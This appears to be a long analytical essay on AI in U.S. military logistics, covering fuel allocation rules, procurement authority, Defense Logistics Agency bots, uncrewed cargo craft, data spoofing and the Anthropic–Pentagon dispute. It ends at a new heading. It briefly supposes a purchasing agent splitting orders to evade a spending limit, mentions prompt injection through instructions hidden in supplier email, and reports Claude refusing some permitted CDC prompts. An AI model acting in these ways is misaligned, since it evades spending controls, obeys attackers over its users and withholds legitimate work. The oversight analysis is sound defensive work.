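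The Bravo Company message is an illustration, and the reported results come from artillery. At Ivy Sting 1, an exercise in Colorado in September 2025, the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 software to pass fire missions from the targeting cell to the guns. Olsen, an Army colonel who works on requirements for command systems, writes that soldiers at every level preferred it to the old system. He reports that early logistics experiments shortened decision cycles and improved planning, but only when units supplied timely and reliable data. He gives no figures for forecast accuracy or shortages avoided. In January 2026 he still called the system a prototype and expected a larger test of predictive logistics at a later exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6.

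Olsen also argues that logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI because its decisions concern readiness and resupply rather than lethal action. This is reasonable for routine supplies such as boots and batteries, but not for fuel just before an attack.

The Marine Corps' "logistics decision engine" is a commercial product called Manifest, made by Tagup. To check whether a deployed unit has what it needs, a Marine planner must now search several databases and build a spreadsheet, and collecting the data can take days. Hlad reported in August that Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether Manifest can do this within hours and produce several plans, showing how each would affect readiness, cost and operational risk. Tagup has loaded data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts into the system. Planners can ask it questions in plain language.

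Comparing plans on three measures is better than showing one "optimal" plan because it shows the trade-offs. The measured results come from a narrower task than planning for a whole theatre. Tagup reports that in Marine medical logistics its software cut purchasing costs by 25 per cent and the amount of materiel handled by 30 per cent, "with no compromise to readiness". These are the company's own figures, and they depend on how it measured readiness. A clinic that buys less can look equally ready for months, then run short on a day with many casualties.

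Commanders still have good reason to want AI's help. According to Hlad, Major General Gavin Gardner told reporters that his command, which supplies the Army in the Pacific, uses AI to decide what to stock forward because it cannot afford to stock everything. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* similarly predicts that AI tools will shorten planning and improve decisions under uncertainty. However, whether decisions improve depends on what planners are trying to achieve, which a faster optimiser cannot determine.

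### Sharing 70,000 litres between two units

Suppose unit A needs 60,000 litres of fuel for the next ten hours and unit B needs 40,000, but only 70,000 are available. The staff asks the software to minimise the total shortage. This sounds sensible, but it does not determine who gets the fuel. If A receives *a* litres and B receives *b*, the total shortage is:

(60,000 − *a*) + (40,000 − *b*) = 100,000 − 70,000 = 30,000

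The answer is 30,000 litres for every split that uses all the fuel and gives neither unit more than it needs. A could receive anything from 30,000 to 60,000. The staff needs another rule to choose between the splits:

| Rule | Unit A receives | Unit B receives | Hours of fuel for A | Hours of fuel for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets the same share of its need | 42,000 | 28,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Each is short by the same number of litres | 45,000 | 25,000 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
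| A has priority | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 2.5 |
| B has priority | 30,000 | 40,000 | 5 | 10 |
| A has priority, but B gets at least 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 8.3 | 5 |

The right rule for dividing the fuel depends on what the colonel wants the two units to do. Equal shares may be the worst choice, even though they look fair. If A must run for nine hours to reach its objective, seven hours of fuel will leave its tanks stranded. B may only have to hold a hill, and 10,000 litres might be enough for that. On another day, B might need more fuel to withdraw before the enemy surrounds it.

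If nobody chooses a rule, the software will still show a plan. The simplex method, a common way to solve such problems, stops at an extreme solution, so it would give either A or B everything it needs. The software could correctly label either plan "optimal". Which unit it favours may depend on something as trivial as the order in which a clerk listed them. A small penalty for truck mileage, added to save wear, would also break the tie in favour of the nearer unit.

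Numerical weights can mislead a staff too. If the colonel slightly prefers A, a programmer might count each litre of A's shortage as 1.01 and each litre of B's as 1. The optimiser would then give A its full 60,000 litres, just as it would with a weight of 10. Penalising the square of each shortage would make the preference gradual, because large shortages would count for much more than small ones. Equal weights would then give A 45,000 litres and B 25,000, and counting A's shortage double would give A 50,000 and B 20,000. The colonel should not have to know this mathematics, but she should see how the software divides fuel in a few invented shortages before she approves its settings.

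The colonel has authority over both units, so she should set the rule, as she would any other fuel priority. A programmer can turn her priority into numbers but should not choose it by default. She could cover many convoys with one order, for example that A has priority until noon, that B must never fall below 10,000 litres, and that the software must refer the decision to her if it cannot meet both conditions.

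The screen should show the rule in a sentence beside the plan, with the name of the person who set it and the time it expires. It should also show what each unit would get under two or three other rules, in hours of operation as well as litres, because "2.5 hours" is a clearer warning than "10,000 litres". It should show when several plans score equally. The major could then see that the plan is based on the colonel's priority and not on some fact about fuel that he has missed.

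### Who may direct supplies and who may spend

An Army colonel can divide the fuel her brigade already has, but theatre-wide planning software will often recommend using somebody else's. She cannot take fuel that belongs to the Marines, even if it is the nearest spare supply. Federal law gives a combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of American operations in a region, authoritative direction over logistics for the forces assigned to the command. Joint doctrine calls this directive authority for logistics. In a crisis, the commander can use it to order one service's units to supply another's. The commander may have a subordinate manage a shared supply such as fuel, but doctrine does not allow the authority itself to be delegated. Planning software should therefore flag any recommendation to transfer supplies between services, so that it reaches someone who can order the transfer.

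Command also does not include the power to sign contracts. Federal purchasing rules reserve that power for contracting officers, whose written warrants may limit the value or type of contract they can sign. If the colonel tells a local haulier to start work without going through a contracting officer, she has made an "unauthorised commitment", and the government need not honour it unless an official with the right authority approves it afterwards. An AI agent that accepts a supplier's offer would raise the same problem unless a contracting officer had authorised that kind of purchase in advance.

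Before a payment is made, a certifying officer confirms that it is legal and correct, and can be personally liable to repay the government if it is not. The government can grant relief if the officer relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable diligence. Staff who negligently give the officer wrong information can also be liable. What reasonable diligence requires is unclear when software prepared the records, so certifying officers have a strong personal interest in knowing how well the software was tested.

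### One order from request to payment

The diagnostic software in the earlier maintenance example flagged 67 vehicles, although only 18 were about to fail. Suppose every flag concerned the same kind of gearbox bearing, at $900 each, and an agent in the brigade's support battalion orders one for each flag. The order comes to $60,300. It then has to pass several people or systems, and each checks something different:

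| Step | Who decides | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Brigade supply officer | Whether the brigade needs 67 bearings |
| Existing stock | Whoever controls the stock, up to the combatant commander | Whether another unit can supply them |
| Funds | Budget officer | Whether the brigade has the money |
| Contract | Contracting officer, or software working within approved rules | Whether the supplier is eligible and the price reasonable |
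| Receipt | Receiving clerk | Whether 67 usable bearings arrived |
| Payment | Certifying officer | Whether the order, receipt and invoice match, and whether the payment is legal |

Mechanics have already checked the flagged vehicles, and only 21 need work. The supply officer could cut the order from 67 bearings to 21, for $18,900. If she approves all 67 without asking the mechanics, nobody later is likely to notice the excess. No other unit has bearings to spare, the brigade has the money, and the price is fair. The clerk counts 67 bearings against an order for 67, and the certifying officer sees three documents that match. Everyone has done their job, but the brigade has spent $41,400 on 46 bearings that it may never use, while another brigade may be waiting for some.

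Six approvals therefore provide only one real check on the quantity. The agent's request should show the number of confirmed faults next to the number of bearings ordered, because the supply officer is the person who can act on the difference. She may still decide to order extra before a long operation.

A spending limit on each order would not solve the problem either. With a limit of $15,000, the agent could order up to 16 bearings at a time and get all 67 in five orders. Federal rules forbid splitting a purchase to avoid a threshold, but an agent told to get parts quickly might still do it. A limit on total spending per item per month would be harder to evade.

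The Defense Logistics Agency buys spare parts and other supplies for the armed forces, many of them through an automated program whose award criteria are public. Under its *Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions* (2026), the program can award a contract with no buyer involved, up to the simplified acquisition threshold, which is generally $350,000. It considers only quotations that comply exactly with the request and compares them on "price alone", after a few fixed adjustments such as adding $200 for unused government surplus. Ties are broken first in favor of domestic products, then small businesses, and then faster delivery.

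A quotation can qualify even if its delivery time differs from the one the agency asked for. Suppose one supplier offers to deliver the bearing in 180 days for $900, and another in 20 days for $905. If both quotations qualify and no filter sends the purchase to a buyer, the cheaper one wins. On an order for 21 bearings, the brigade would save $105 and wait another 160 days. Choosing on price alone is defensible for routine stock, since it is simple, hard to manipulate and easy to audit, but it is a poor approach when fuel trucks are off the road for lack of the part.

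Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Part 13*, a section of its purchasing directive, most stock items are candidates for automated buying. The head of the contracting activity, a senior purchasing official, must approve the exclusion of a particular item or request, and the organisation must record the reason and report it monthly. A different official, the procurement process owner, approves changes to the system's ability to exclude items. Purchases that require testing of a supplier's first units always go to a person. Many newer AI tools lack such preset limits with named owners. But automation is still the default, so a brigade with an urgent need depends on someone noticing it in time to request an exclusion.

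### The Defense Logistics Agency's "digital employees"

The Defense Logistics Agency was automating its work long before it used AI agents. By 2021 it had put bots into 109 processes since 2018, 86 of which needed no human interaction, according to *Pentagon’s logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency* (Molinaro, 2021). By late 2025 it was handling about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, wanted fewer of those orders to drop out of the automated process and need a person to fix them. In September 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that nearly 200 agentic bots were already running autonomously.

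Earlier in the year, Roberts had described a more modest role for AI. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reported his view that AI should enable decisions rather than make them, and that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he presented the "digital employee" as an assistant to the workforce.

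An agent that does clerical work can run by itself without making important decisions. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* describes agents in customer service and IT that answer questions such as when a delivery will arrive. Other uses come closer to a decision. *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025) describes an agency tool that identifies vendors that may supply counterfeit or overpriced items. If buyers avoid every firm it flags without checking the evidence, the tool is choosing suppliers. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) describes plans for agents that work in the background and flag matters for staff. These agents would also influence which problems staff never look at.

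Agents may also influence decisions about what kind of equipment to buy, which affect far more money than the choice of a supplier for bearings. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), published in October, reported on the use of agents at the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

The statement that AI does not make decisions also leaves out ordinary automation, which Roberts distinguishes from AI. A program that compares prices by fixed rules does not need AI, but it can still award a contract and commit public money without a human buyer. A policy that kept every decision away from AI would not cover such a program. It is better to base the human check on the value and consequences of the award than on whether a machine-learning model was involved.

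The agency describes several checks on its software. Its AI Center of Excellence, created in June 2024, keeps an inventory of the agency's AI and sets guidance for its use. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a team that builds bots for the agency's Weapons Support branch. Before building a bot, the team interviews the people who do the job and maps the process and the policies that apply. It then tests the bot under a wide range of conditions and keeps test plans and demonstration videos for auditors. These precautions are sensible, but these bots follow fixed rules, and the same tests may not be enough for an agent that chooses its own steps.

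Roberts also prefers "deterministic" models, which give the same output for the same input, to tools like ChatGPT for the agency's main logistics work. This makes testing easier, but a deterministic forecast based on an old stock count repeats the same mistake every time. GovCIO Media & Research's *DLA CIO* reports that the agency protects its data with multifactor authentication and a zero-trust network. These help keep intruders out but do not correct a wrong entry by an authorised clerk.

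Most of the checks Skelton describes happen before a bot starts work. Checking its work afterwards need not take much time. The Weapons Support bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or roughly 14 minutes a record. If staff redid one record in a hundred by hand, they would use about 180 of those hours and find out whether a rule or data source had changed since the tests. For agents that can spend money or change orders, a 1 per cent sample might be too small, and staff should check every large or unusual action.

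Calling an AI agent a "digital employee" can also make it easy to overlook that the agent has no supervisor. A human purchasing clerk has a manager, a list of permitted actions and a limit on what they may approve. Each agent needs the same, including a named person who can suspend it at any hour. The agency wants to send fewer orders to people. Better software should fix orders that stop because of a misspelt address, but a person should still see an order that stops because the price has tripled.

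### Better rules or better forecasts

Waller (2026), a professor of supply chain management, argues in *The Army doesn’t need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture* that the Army's main problem is unclear authority over resupply. He wants the Army to settle who may trigger a delivery, on what signals, and within what limits when communications fail. Without this, he argues, AI will only speed up a reactive system.

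Waller describes a brigade spread over 200 kilometres, in which two battalions use more fuel than planned and separately send emergency requests. The supply headquarters, which has only partial information, gives both requests priority and uses up its scarce trucks and aircraft. The extra traffic also makes the supply system easier for an enemy to find. His remedy comes from retail, where some shops stopped placing their own orders and let suppliers restock them according to what customers bought. In the Army, a central cell would watch consumption and send supplies under rules agreed beforehand. Units would have their own limits to follow when the network failed.

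The fuel example supports much of his case. A perfect forecast that A needs 60,000 litres and B needs 40,000 still does not determine who should go short. A bad allocation rule can also undermine a good forecast. If units receive the same percentage of what they request, B can gain by exaggerating. If it asks for 60,000 litres instead of 40,000, each unit gets 35,000, and B gains 7,000 litres at A's expense. A will probably exaggerate next time. Allocating fuel by measured consumption, as Waller suggests, would remove much of the incentive without requiring a better optimiser.

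But better forecasts sometimes remove the need to choose between A and B. If more accurate data showed that A needed only 45,000 litres and B only 25,000, the 70,000 litres would cover both. The Army has to work on forecasts and authority at the same time, because a central cell that sends supplies based on bad data will make larger mistakes than a single battalion would.

Waller's evidence is also mostly an analogy with shops, which stay in one place and whose suppliers are not attacked. A retailer can restock from sales data because today's sales help predict tomorrow's, but a battalion's fuel use yesterday may be a poor guide to what it needs if it attacks tomorrow. Its commander may know about the attack before it shows up in any sensor data, so the central cell must let her ask for more than the data justify. Waller proposes a pilot with one family of repair parts or medical supplies,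 which would measure readiness, shortages and emergency deliveries. That would be a fair test, and spare parts are a safer place to start than fuel.

### How much precision a front-line unit can use

Precision sustainment is the Army's term for delivering what a unit needs, when and where it needs it. The approach has critics inside the service, including Major Brian Mathews, who titled an article in Army Sustainment "Precision Sustainment: The Wrong Approach for Tactical Units". The objection deserves serious consideration on statistical grounds, because small units' needs are harder to forecast than those of large units.

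Suppose each of nine companies uses an average of 10,000 litres of fuel a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of 4,000 litres. To have enough for nearly every day, a company might keep two standard deviations in reserve, for a total of 18,000 litres. The nine companies would then need 162,000 litres. If the brigade holds the fuel in one place, a quiet day in one company can offset a busy day in another. The standard deviation of their combined use is then 12,000 litres rather than 36,000, and the brigade needs only 114,000 litres. An optimiser set to reduce stock would therefore move fuel from the companies to the brigade depot.

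That saving of 48,000 litres assumes that the companies use the most fuel on different days. In a large battle, their fuel use may all rise together, which would eliminate the saving. A company that the enemy has cut off also cannot use fuel in a depot 30 kilometres away. It is therefore safer to rely on precise forecasts when deciding what to ship across the Pacific or hold at a large depot than when deciding whether to remove the last reserve from a company at the front.

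Large reserves also need more trucks, slow a unit down and give the enemy more to attack. Gardner's point that the Army cannot stock everything applies to a brigade as well. The colonel has to decide how much risk of running out she will accept in return for lighter, faster companies. She might let the software reduce the stock in the brigade depot but bar it from counting the last 8,000 litres in each company as spare.

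## Keeping control when links fail, data are false or a supplier withdraws

An enemy that isolates one of the colonel's companies can also cut her link to the machines that supply it. Jamming may block her orders to a cargo boat, and her major may approve a plan based on false data. She can also lose access to software through a contract dispute with its supplier. In all three cases the software may be working as designed, so testing it for faults will not prevent the loss of control.

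### Limits for unmanned cargo craft

The U.S. Army is short of boats in the Pacific and wants up to 100 uncrewed ones to fill the gap (Seck, *Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap*, 2026). It also plans to add autonomous functions to vessels that keep their crews (Trevithick, *How The U.S. Army's 'Navy' Aims To Go More Autonomous*, 2026). Robert Mantz, the Pentagon official responsible for contested-logistics technology, argues that autonomous delivery keeps troops out of danger and complicates the enemy's targeting (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges*, 2026). But if an uncrewed boat loses its radio link, there is nobody on board to change the plan.

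Preset limits partly make up for this. Suppose the cut-off company holds a strip of coast six hours by sea from the brigade's depot, and an unmanned boat is bringing it 8,000 litres of fuel. The colonel might set limits like these for the boat, and similar ones for a cargo aircraft and a driverless truck:

| Limit | Cargo boat | Cargo aircraft | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A lane two kilometres wide, clear of the ferry route | A corridor and height band away from crewed aircraft | Two named roads that avoid villages |
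| Time | Unload and leave before sunrise | Land with enough power left to fly back | Travel only in darkness |
| Cargo | Fuel, up to 8,000 litres | Medical supplies, up to 50 kilograms | Food and water |
| Stop or turn back if | A vessel blocks the lane or the position sensors disagree | Wind exceeds the tested limit | A person or obstacle is on the road |
| If the link fails | Wait at a point offshore for up to two hours, then return | Fly to a named emergency site and land | Pull off the road and wait |

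The last row is the hardest to get right. A truck can usually stop safely, but an aircraft cannot wait in the air for long. If a boat always returns when its link fails, an enemy who learns the rule could stop every delivery with a jammer. If it always carries on, it might deliver its fuel to a beach the enemy has taken. Waiting offshore is a compromise, although it leaves the boat exposed for two hours.

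A link often shows signs of trouble before it fails, such as late position reports or repeated messages. One silent boat may have a broken antenna, but if four go silent in the same strait, jamming is more likely and the staff should hold back the fifth. The screen should show how long ago each boat last reported, because an old position can look like a current one. As a fallback, soldiers on the beach could carry a short-range radio to tell the boat to land or stay away. The company also needs enough reserve fuel to last until a crewed boat or a helicopter can reach it.

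Trials in 2026 tested parts of this. *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026) reports that autonomous boats helped escort an Army vessel. *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* (Burgess, 2026) describes Pacific demonstrations in which six HavocAI boats escorted an Army logistics ship and responded on their own to an approaching vessel. That account comes from HavocAI's chief executive, and one approaching vessel is a much easier test than a strait full of fishing boats. An enemy could also send cheap decoys towards the ship to draw its escorts away.

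In October, Schmid (2026) reported in *US Army Helicopter Flight Puts Autonomous Barge Tech To The Test* the first landing of a military helicopter on an autonomous barge for resupply. The helicopter's crew needs to know before approaching whether the barge will hold its course if its link fails.

### How far the boat resembles a subordinate

Like the lieutenant who turned his convoy south on the colonel's intent, a boat can act without asking, within limits a commander set earlier. This comparison reminds staff writing orders to give the boat's operators the purpose of the delivery as well as the route.

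One difference between the lieutenant and the boat is how they handle situations the order did not cover. If the lieutenant meets the company's own trucks coming back up the road, he will realise that the company has moved and that his delivery no longer makes sense. A boat with simple rules would carry on to the empty beach. More capable software might reach the lieutenant's conclusion, but the colonel would then be relying on an inference that nobody had tested or authorised, and she could not hold the boat accountable if it was wrong.

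Boats with the same software are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lieutenants each handle one delivery, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of falling for an enemy trick. The chance that all ten are fooled is about one in ten trillion. If ten boats share software and meet the same trick, the chance of losing all ten deliveries could be close to 5 per cent. The average loss is half a delivery in both cases, but the boats are far more likely to leave every company without fuel on the same night. The staff can reduce this risk by sending some supplies along another route or on a crewed vessel.

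### Why an authorisation needs an expiry time

When the boat sets out, soldiers at the landing site report that it is safe. Suppose that in each hour there is a 3 per cent chance that it becomes unsafe, perhaps because enemy troops come within range, and that it then stays unsafe. The chance that the site has become unsafe after *t* hours is:

1 − 0.97^*t*

This risk passes 5 per cent after about 1 hour 40 minutes, is 17 per cent when the boat arrives after six hours, and reaches 26 per cent after ten hours. An approval that was reasonable at the depot may therefore be a poor basis for landing, even though nobody has made a mistake and nothing on the boat has failed.

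If 5 per cent is the most risk the colonel will accept, she should give two authorisations: one to sail, which can last for the whole voyage, and one to land, which should expire 1 hour 40 minutes after the latest report from the site. If the permission to land expires, the boat waits offshore until the soldiers on the beach confirm that the site is safe. They can do this by short-range radio even if jamming has cut the link to the brigade. For a cargo of blood, she might accept more risk and allow a longer period.

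The expiry time depends heavily on the hourly risk, which is usually an estimate:

| Chance of becoming unsafe each hour | Time until the risk passes 5% | Risk after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 hours 6 minutes | 10% |
| 3% | 1 hour 41 minutes | 26% |
| 10% | 29 minutes | 65% |

The calculation also assumes that the hourly risk is constant, which it rarely is near an enemy. Suppose it is 1 per cent an hour for the last four hours of darkness and 10 per cent an hour after sunrise. The total risk is just under 4 per cent at sunrise and passes 5 per cent about six minutes later. In that case, an order to land only before sunrise would be simpler than any formula and just as safe.

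### How false data steer a plan

An enemy who can change the data the software reads may not need to block any orders. In an article for the U.S. Army, Captain Lydia Aguirre lists malware in sustainment databases and false GPS signals that misdirect convoys among the threats to logistics in the Pacific. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of weak satellite signals, so a transmitter that sends stronger counterfeit signals can make the receiver report a position several kilometres away. If the false position drifts slowly from the true one, the driver may see nothing odd on the screen.

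Changing a stock record can do as much damage as misdirecting a truck. The sergeant who hid his fuel thefts misled the software that way, and an enemy intruder could steer a convoy the same way. If the intruder changes the northern depot's record from 6,500 litres to 65,000, the software will recommend sending the next convoy south. The major will approve the recommendation in good faith, and the intruder will in effect have decided where the fuel goes.

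An enemy can also exploit the software's caution. Aguirre describes AI tools that combine threat reports, terrain and weather to steer convoys away from ambushes. If an enemy plants false reports of mines on two of three roads, such a tool may send the convoy down the third, where the ambush is. AI agents that read messages and documents are also vulnerable, because an attacker can hide instructions in a supplier's email, such as an instruction to change a delivery address.

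The GovCIO Media & Research report says the Defense Logistics Agency uses purchasing rules to make its main contractors ensure that their subcontractors meet federal cybersecurity standards. This should make it harder to corrupt records through a small supplier, but it will not protect a truck's GPS receiver. At the conference DefenseScoop covered, Brent Ingraham, the Army's assistant secretary for acquisition and logistics, said that commanders must be able to trust their data and that the military still had to work out how to ensure its validity.

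### Checks that do not share the same data

Two screens that draw on one database will show the same errors, so a useful check needs another source. Staff can check a truck's reported position against its travel time. If it left 40 minutes ago and averages 30 kilometres an hour, it should be about 20 kilometres away. If GPS puts it 35 kilometres away, someone should radio the driver and ask what he can see. A boat's crew can check GPS against a position worked out from compass and speed, or match the coastline on the radar to a chart.

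Stock records can be checked with simple arithmetic. If the northern depot held 31,500 litres yesterday, received none and issued 25,000, it should have 6,500 today. A record of 65,000 fails this check. But if an intruder also entered a false delivery of 58,500 litres, the record would pass, and only someone measuring the tank would find the difference.

The staff cannot measure every tank every day. Suppose the brigade draws on 20 depots and phones five of them, chosen at random, each day. It has a 25 per cent chance of finding a single false record on the first day and an 87 per cent chance within a week. That is fast enough to catch slow theft, but not a record the enemy changed for tonight's attack. The major should therefore also phone any depot whose figure determines where fuel goes that night, which takes a few minutes. He should use a number he already has, since the intruder may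 have changed the one in the system.

Any sudden change that favours one plan is a warning sign, as is a record that conflicts with what people on the spot report. If the staff suspect deception, they should freeze the affected records and return to the last figures someone confirmed in person. They should also recheck plans already approved, because a convoy may still be following one.

AI can help find false data, and Aguirre expects it to detect cyber threats to logistics command systems. It could spot a depot that reports far more fuel than its trucks could have delivered. But if it learns from records that an intruder has been altering for months, it may treat the false pattern as normal.

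### Practising without the software

Manual methods let staff check the software's recommendations when they distrust the data, and keep working when the network fails. Staff need to practice these methods, because an officer who has only ever approved recommendations may not know how long a loaded convoy takes on a mountain road. Staff who can plan by hand are also more likely to notice when the software's plan makes no sense.

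A manual fallback will handle much less work. In the earlier example, the convoy software produced 600 recommendations a day. If planning one movement by hand takes 20 minutes, two officers working ten hours each can plan 60. The colonel has to decide in advance which 60 movements matter most, probably those carrying fuel, ammunition and medical supplies. Everything else stays on its last confirmed schedule. An exercise that switches the software off for a full day would be more realistic than one that does so for an hour, because staff could wait out an hour without using the fallback. Ideally, the organisers would also plant a few false stock records beforehand.

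Practice takes time that the brigade bought the software to save. One day a month is about 3 per cent of the staff's time, which seems reasonable for a unit that expects jamming but may be too much for an ordinary warehouse in Ohio. Shannon Judd of Amazon Web Services, speaking on the same panel as Ingraham, described one technical fallback, AI that runs locally when a satellite link fails. This keeps the software available but does not keep its data up to date.

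Ingraham suggested that a soldier who can change software in the field is probably as important now as one who can turn a wrench. Such a soldier could save a convoy when a data format changes overnight. The change could also create a version that nobody else has tested, so the soldier should be able to restore the previous version quickly, and someone with authority over the software should know about the change.

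### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A commander can also lose software that works well if its supplier and her government disagree. The clearest case involves Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, which U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

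In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and made the designation formal in early March. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

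A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the court found no evidence for this. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

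On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company due process and broken the law used to make the designation. The court added that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that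 two of the judges had suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the designation. Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out one company, and the Pentagon conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The argument about trust is specific to Anthropic, and the two courts disagreed about how much weight it deserves.

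The September ruling therefore leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in force, despite the August ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

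The scope of the removal order may matter most to a logistics officer. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, which would have included a fuel-planning tool built on Claude. The Pentagon ended the relationship, while Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. A plan for losing a supplier should therefore cover the possibility that one's own government decides to stop using it.

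### A supplier's limits: safeguard or rival

The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know how their products fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. Armies already follow manufacturers' load limits on cranes. A supplier's limit can also prevent a use that is legal only because lawmakers have not yet considered it.

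The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide which lawful operations to carry out. In a statement for the America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said there was a real prospect of new "red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A commander who plans around a model needs to know that its terms of use will be the same next month.

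The crane comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude's maker has evidence about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, which is partly a technical question. Congress would normally decide how much surveillance Americans should accept, because that is a political question. But Congress had not decided, and a company does not have to sell its product for every legal purpose.

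Commanders can plan around a supplier's limit much more easily if it is fixed in advance than if it needs a decision during an operation. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If such a call were required, a company executive outside the chain of command would be deciding whether an operation could go ahead.

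Punishing a supplier for its limits also has drawbacks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, criticised the September ruling for widening the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). A company that fears exclusion may be slower to warn the military about what its model does badly, which would make the software harder to use safely.

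### What the no-disable clause settles

NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum on national security AI, addresses the fear that a supplier could switch off a system in wartime. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no outsider can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

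The clause would protect the colonel from an overnight update that changed every recommendation. It could also delay an urgent repair, because a supplier that finds a dangerous fault would need approval to fix it. The contract should therefore say who can give that approval at short notice. The clause cannot keep a bankrupt supplier in business or force a company to sell its next model. It is also unclear whether a contractual restriction without technical enforcement counts as a capability to "prevent use". The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who has the authority to limit its use.

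### The case for replaceable models

The memorandum also tells agencies to adopt models from several suppliers faster. Wei and Shu point out that a supplier can shape military decisions without meaning to, for example when its model is so convenient that staff adapt their habits to its limits. They argue that using several suppliers requires letting commercial models analyse data but keeping the controls described earlier, such as logging and final approval, in state-owned software. Each model would also deliver its output in the same format, so that staff could replace one without rebuilding the rest.

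They propose asking whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. For the convoy software, the first fallback might be the last approved version running on the brigade's own computers, if the contract and any removal order allow it. The next might be a second supplier's model, then a fixed rule such as "refill the battalion with the fewest hours of fuel", and finally the manual plan for the 60 most important movements. The staff should start preparing to switch when a supplier proposes new terms or announces an end date for a model, or when refusals increase. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adapted it to the agency's work.

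Replacing a model is harder than replacing a truck because the second model makes different mistakes, so what the major has learned about the first may mislead him. The staff can prepare by running both models on the same cases. If the models disagree on 5 per cent of 600 daily recommendations, the staff has 30 differences to examine, which would take three hours at six minutes each. That is too much work for every day but manageable once a month. Agreement between the models is weak evidence that the data are correct, because both would send the convoy south if both read the false stock record.

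Making models replaceable also leaves open the question of who should limit their use. A government that can easily change suppliers can replace one that refuses a particular use with one that allows it. Wei and Shu want the state to keep such limits in its own software, so officials would have to write them and could remove them.

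## Human approval of AI-assisted targeting

When a false stock record sends fuel to the wrong battalion, staff can usually send another convoy, but nobody can undo a strike on a school that an outdated record put on a target list. Armed forces therefore have several people check a target before anyone fires at it. AI now helps with much of that work, so each of those people needs a way to tell whether the software is wrong.

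### From detection to strike

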